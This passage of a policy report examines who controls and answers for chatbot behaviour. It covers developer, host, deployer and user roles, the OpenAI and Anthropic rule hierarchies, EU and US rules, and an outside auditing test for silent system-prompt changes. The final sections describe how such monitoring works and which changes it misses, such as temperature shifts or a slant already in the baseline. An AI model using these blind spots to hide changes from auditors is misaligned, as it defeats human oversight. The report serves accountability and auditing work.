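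Four roles matter, and one company can hold several of them. xAI, for example, trained Grok, runs it, and writes the prompt for its public chatbot. With an open-weight model, each role can belong to a different party.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the weights | Training methods and its own hidden instructions | Weights, and the limits it trains into the model | Any configuration it thinks of |
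| Host | Serving software, compression and filters | All of these, and the default settings | Its service before and after a change |
| Deployer | Its own prompt and tools | These, and any settings the API offers | Its own product, before launch and after each edit |
| User | The conversation | The question, and any options in the app | A few answers at a time |

A deployer may not see all the text its model receives. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) reserves the right to insert system messages into API requests and notes that the deployer may not know about them. Convovo had to infer from the token count that its Grok requests contained extra text.

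Users also can't rely on a model's name to know which model they are using. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on August 6, while the coding product Codex kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe a router that sends sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one the user picked. ChatGPT tells users which model is active only if they ask.

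### How OpenAI divides authority

The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI calls its API customers "developers", and this report calls them deployers.

| Level | Source | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec | Nobody |
| System | The Spec, or OpenAI's hidden messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer's instructions, and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI. The deployer can also override the defaults |
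| User | The user's requests, and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the deployer. The user can also override the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Anyone above, even implicitly through context |

These levels come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI published a new version on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", though the new version moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root to user level.

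Political neutrality is only a user-level default. The model should approach contested questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a viewpoint. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not treat a guess about what people want to hear as such a request.

The 2025 version includes an example similar to the persona experiments. A deployer tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The approved reply begins with "No" and argues the case. If the model offers a range of perspectives, it breaks the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the deployer's instruction, but generally allows such instructions. However, some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies, and a deployer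 can lose its account for them.

A deployer may have the model argue against affirmative action, but a root rule prevents the deployer from having it discriminate by protected traits when it helps people make decisions. OpenAI gives the example of two identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria, which the model must give the same score.

Users have fairly few protections when they reach the model through someone else's product. If a deployer allows only metric units and a user asks for miles, the model should by default say that it can't use miles. It may keep its instructions confidential, but it should refuse to discuss them rather than lie about them, except as a last resort.

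OpenAI makes stronger promises to ChatGPT users. It commits to being transparent about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and says that customization should never override anything above the guideline level. It encourages API deployers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to, partly because users can always go to ChatGPT for "a transparent experience". That option is little help to users who don't know that a deployer has told their chatbot to take a side.

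This hierarchy ranks written instructions and does not cover temperature. The only numerical setting listed in the 2025 version is a limit on output length. A deployer that raises the temperature, where the API still allows it, therefore does not override any rule, even if the model then breaks rules more often.

The hierarchy is also only a goal. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well the models follow it.

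### How Anthropic divides authority

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, *operators* who build on its API, and users. Operators are what this report calls deployers. They can change Claude's default behaviour, restrict what it does, give users more permissions and give it a persona with another name, all within Anthropic's usage policies.

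Operators can't turn Claude against the basic interests of the people it talks to, or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Users are also entitled to know when Claude isn't helping. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that allows Claude to keep its reasons to itself, but not to give a deliberately worse answer and pass it off as its best. When an operator's prompt doesn't cover a request, Claude should usually help. For instance, a customer service bot for one software product can typically answer a general coding question.

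According to its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic can also give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, which Claude should put ahead of more general forms of helpfulness. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that its model's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

### Which system prompts the public can read

xAI and Anthropic both publish system prompts for their consumer chatbots, xAI on GitHub and Anthropic in its release notes. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec instead. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the Spec as OpenAI's main public document on system instructions.

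The Spec doesn't contain the system prompt that ChatGPT runs on. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI announced a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but didn't include the text in its release notes. Outsiders had good reason to want the text, because a leaked ChatGPT prompt from the period when GPT-4o was flattering users also included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone.

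Even a complete system prompt leaves out much of the configuration, including the temperature, the filters around the model and the pages that a search returns. A prompt published for everyone also can't include what the product remembers about one user. Anthropic's published prompts have also left out the tool descriptions that its apps give the model.

The prompts researchers most want to study may also be unpublished. Kröger and Barkett wanted a real politically biased prompt for their experiments, and the edit that made Grok bring up South Africa was an obvious candidate, but they couldn't use it because xAI had never released it.

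### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses some of the same words differently. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its professional work. A newspaper that builds a voter guide on GPT-6.1 Sol and offers it under its own name would probably be the provider of that guide, while OpenAI would remain the provider of the model. A law firm whose staff use ChatGPT would be a deployer.

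Providers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. A company that modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for this at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a prompt or changing the temperature involves no training, so neither can reach that threshold.

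The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including those for hiring, credit decisions and influencing how people vote. Anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A prompt that told a general chatbot to win votes for one candidate could plausibly change its purpose in this way. A new temperature wouldn't change the purpose, but in a system that is already high-risk, it could count as a substantial modification if nobody had planned for it and it affected whether the system met the Act's requirements.

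As adopted, the Act applied most high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and elections, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay matters less for a typical chatbot with a political slant, which isn't high-risk unless someone intends it to influence votes.

Two other rules cover a wider range of systems. The Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, whether the technique is in the weights or the prompt. A one-sided answer about taxes would rarely meet that standard. Providers of chatbots must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but they don't have to disclose that it has been told to oppose affirmative action.

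### What US federal buyers can ask for

The US rule that deals most directly with system prompts covers federal purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

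The order directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Under the office's December 2025 guidance, agencies should get at least an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. That minimum doesn't include the system prompt, but an agency can ask for more detail.

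A prompt edit alone could break the neutrality rule, since a line telling the model to favour one party is an intentional judgement. The rule would be hard to apply to a temperature change, which encodes no view even if it changes the answers. Neither document covers the versions of Grok and ChatGPT that the public uses.

The neutrality standard is disputed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor that prompted its model to avoid those concepts to meet the standard would be giving it a political instruction.

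### Three tests of responsibility

The law mostly doesn't settle who answers for a change of prompt or temperature, so it helps to ask who chose the setting, who could have foreseen its effect, and who could have prevented the harm.

| Case | Who chose it | Who could foresee the effect | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer edits its own product's prompt | The developer | The developer, by testing | The developer |
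| A deployer assigns a persona | The deployer | The deployer for the intended slant, the developer for some side effects | Both |
| A host silently changes a default | The host, or nobody if it was a mistake | The host | The host |

When a developer edits the prompt of its own product, all three tests give the same result. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit for the replies about South Africa, but responsibility stays with the company, because only xAI could have required a second person to approve the change. Lack of foresight is a better excuse for the antisemitic posts that July, since few people would expect an instruction to match a post's tone to produce praise for Hitler. Still, xAI traced the cause with ablations afterwards, and it could have tested the prompt on hostile threads before launch.

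Responsibility is harder to assign when a system prompt sets a persona. But a deployer that tells a model to answer as a committed conservative has knowingly chosen the slant and should be responsible for it, particularly if the deployer doesn't tell users.

But a persona can also have effects its author never asked for, such as the social traditionalism that came with Bućan's authoritarian right-wing persona or the harmful answers models gave under some of Lu's personas. A small company is unlikely to predict these effects by reading its own prompt. The model's developer can try hundreds of personas before release, so it should share responsibility for side effects it could have found and fixed or warned about.

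A deployer can also fail to get the slant it appears to want. Truth Search, the chatbot of President Trump's social network Truth Social, relies on the AI search engine Perplexity. When Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, Truth Search cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but scored left of centre on both. Truth Social is responsible for the choice of sources. It is less responsible for the political leaning of the answers, which probably came from the underlying system, though it chose to build on that system.

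The third case has happened at OpenAI. On January 10, 2026, the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of ChatGPT's settings, and by mistake also shortened it at a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on February 4 and explained the error in its release notes. For 25 days, anyone who evaluated the model on Extended was testing it with less reasoning time than the label implied. The effect on measured values is unknown, and there may have been none, since reasoning effort made little difference to how firmly Claude Opus 5 chose.

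Nobody chose the change to Extended, so the first test alone would leave nobody responsible. The other two tests point to OpenAI, which could have compared the settings before and after the update. OpenAI has caught other problems this way. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

A deployer using an API has almost no way to guard against a silent change to a default. It can retest on a schedule, but it will discover the change only after its users have received the changed answers. If the host announced every change to a default, with a date, the deployer would have a fair chance to retest. It would be reasonable to expect the deployer to share responsibility only under those conditions.

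### Developer or deployer

Brookings assigns most of the responsibility to developers. It wants them to revisit fine-tuning, build guardrails that are harder to get around, and agree on a shared standard for measuring political bias. It also warns against leaving political answers to "the whims of one-off edits". A good reason to agree is that the developer decides, through training, how far a model will follow a persona. A limit built into the weights protects the users of every product that runs on the model, including products whose deployers do no testing.

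The Brookings analysis also shows a difficulty with this position. It attributes Grok's move to the right mostly to fine-tuning, but Musk promised one of the fixes overnight, which points to the prompt. If experts can't tell which layer caused a shift, they can't easily say which remedy the developer should apply. The same company is responsible for Grok in either case, but if a separate company had written the prompt, mistaking a prompt change for fine-tuning would have put the blame on the wrong company.

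OpenAI leaves most of these choices to deployers, arguing that companies that restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. OpenAI also benefits from this position, because its customers want control and someone other than OpenAI then answers for how they use it.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that only the deployer knows what its product is for. A debate coach, a satirical site and a campaign group all have legitimate uses for a one-sided chatbot, and a developer that had to answer for every persona would probably forbid them all. The deployer is also the only party that can easily test its prompt on the questions its users ask, and Gringras's results suggest that nobody can infer the outcome from tests of other configurations.

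OpenAI's market argument works only if users notice what the deployer has done. Users can tell when a chatbot refuses too much, and they leave. In the affirmative action example, they get a fluent answer with no sign that the deployer chose its viewpoint, so the deployer doesn't lose users over it. This is a strong case for letting deployers assign a viewpoint only if they tell users about it, much as a newspaper labels an opinion column.

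The user is responsible for a shift only when the user caused it. For example, someone who asks for the case against rent control and gets it has no grounds to complain that the answer is biased.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

When a company doesn't disclose a change, outsiders can try to detect it from the model's answers. Kröger and Barkett designed a test for this and used it on Grok 4's prompt. They adapted it from Levin and colleagues' method for checking whether a company had copied someone else's system prompt.

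To monitor a chatbot, an auditor saves a baseline of answers, asks the same questions again at intervals, and uses the test to compare each new batch with the baseline. The auditor doesn't need access to the weights or the system prompt.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the passage of time by changing the prompt between two batches of answers from the same model. Their tests covered religious, political and conspiracy-minded prompt edits on four models. Across all tests, the detection method missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms on 196 unchanged ones.

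Regular monitoring would produce more false alarms. Each check has up to a 5 percent chance of one. If the checks were independent, an auditor who ran one every day would expect about 18 false alarms a year from a chatbot that never changed, and the chance of at least one would pass 50 percent within two weeks. But the checks aren't independent, because they all use the same baseline, and an unusual baseline could set off alarms day after day.

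The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of checks, which gives about 1 in 7,300 for a year of daily checks. The test estimates probabilities by shuffling the answers, so each check would need well over 7,300 shuffles. These take little compute because they require no new answers. The stricter threshold would probably miss few of the edits that Kröger and Barkett's test caught, since the average p-value for those was 0.000 to three decimal places, but it might miss a subtler edit.

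Sensitivity is a bigger problem than false alarms. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift, so an alarm might mean that xAI had rewritten Grok's politics or only that someone had corrected a typo. Kröger and Barkett suggest following up with a measure of political position, but note that existing measures may be too expensive to run often and too coarse to detect a change of emphasis.

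The method could also miss changes that matter. It compares average answers, so it might not detect a higher temperature that made a model less consistent without moving its average. It can't detect a slant that was already there when the auditor collected the baseline. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the system prompt, on a model that otherwise stayed the same. On a live product with web search, the answers could drift because the news changed.

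If the answers from a newspaper's AI voter guide shift overnight, the newspaper may have edited its prompt, the host may have changed a default, or the developer may have updated the weights. The newspaper can narrow down the cause by sending its old prompt through the API and comparing the answers with ones it saved earlier. A reader who noticed the same shift couldn't make this comparison, because they would have neither the prompt nor the saved answers.
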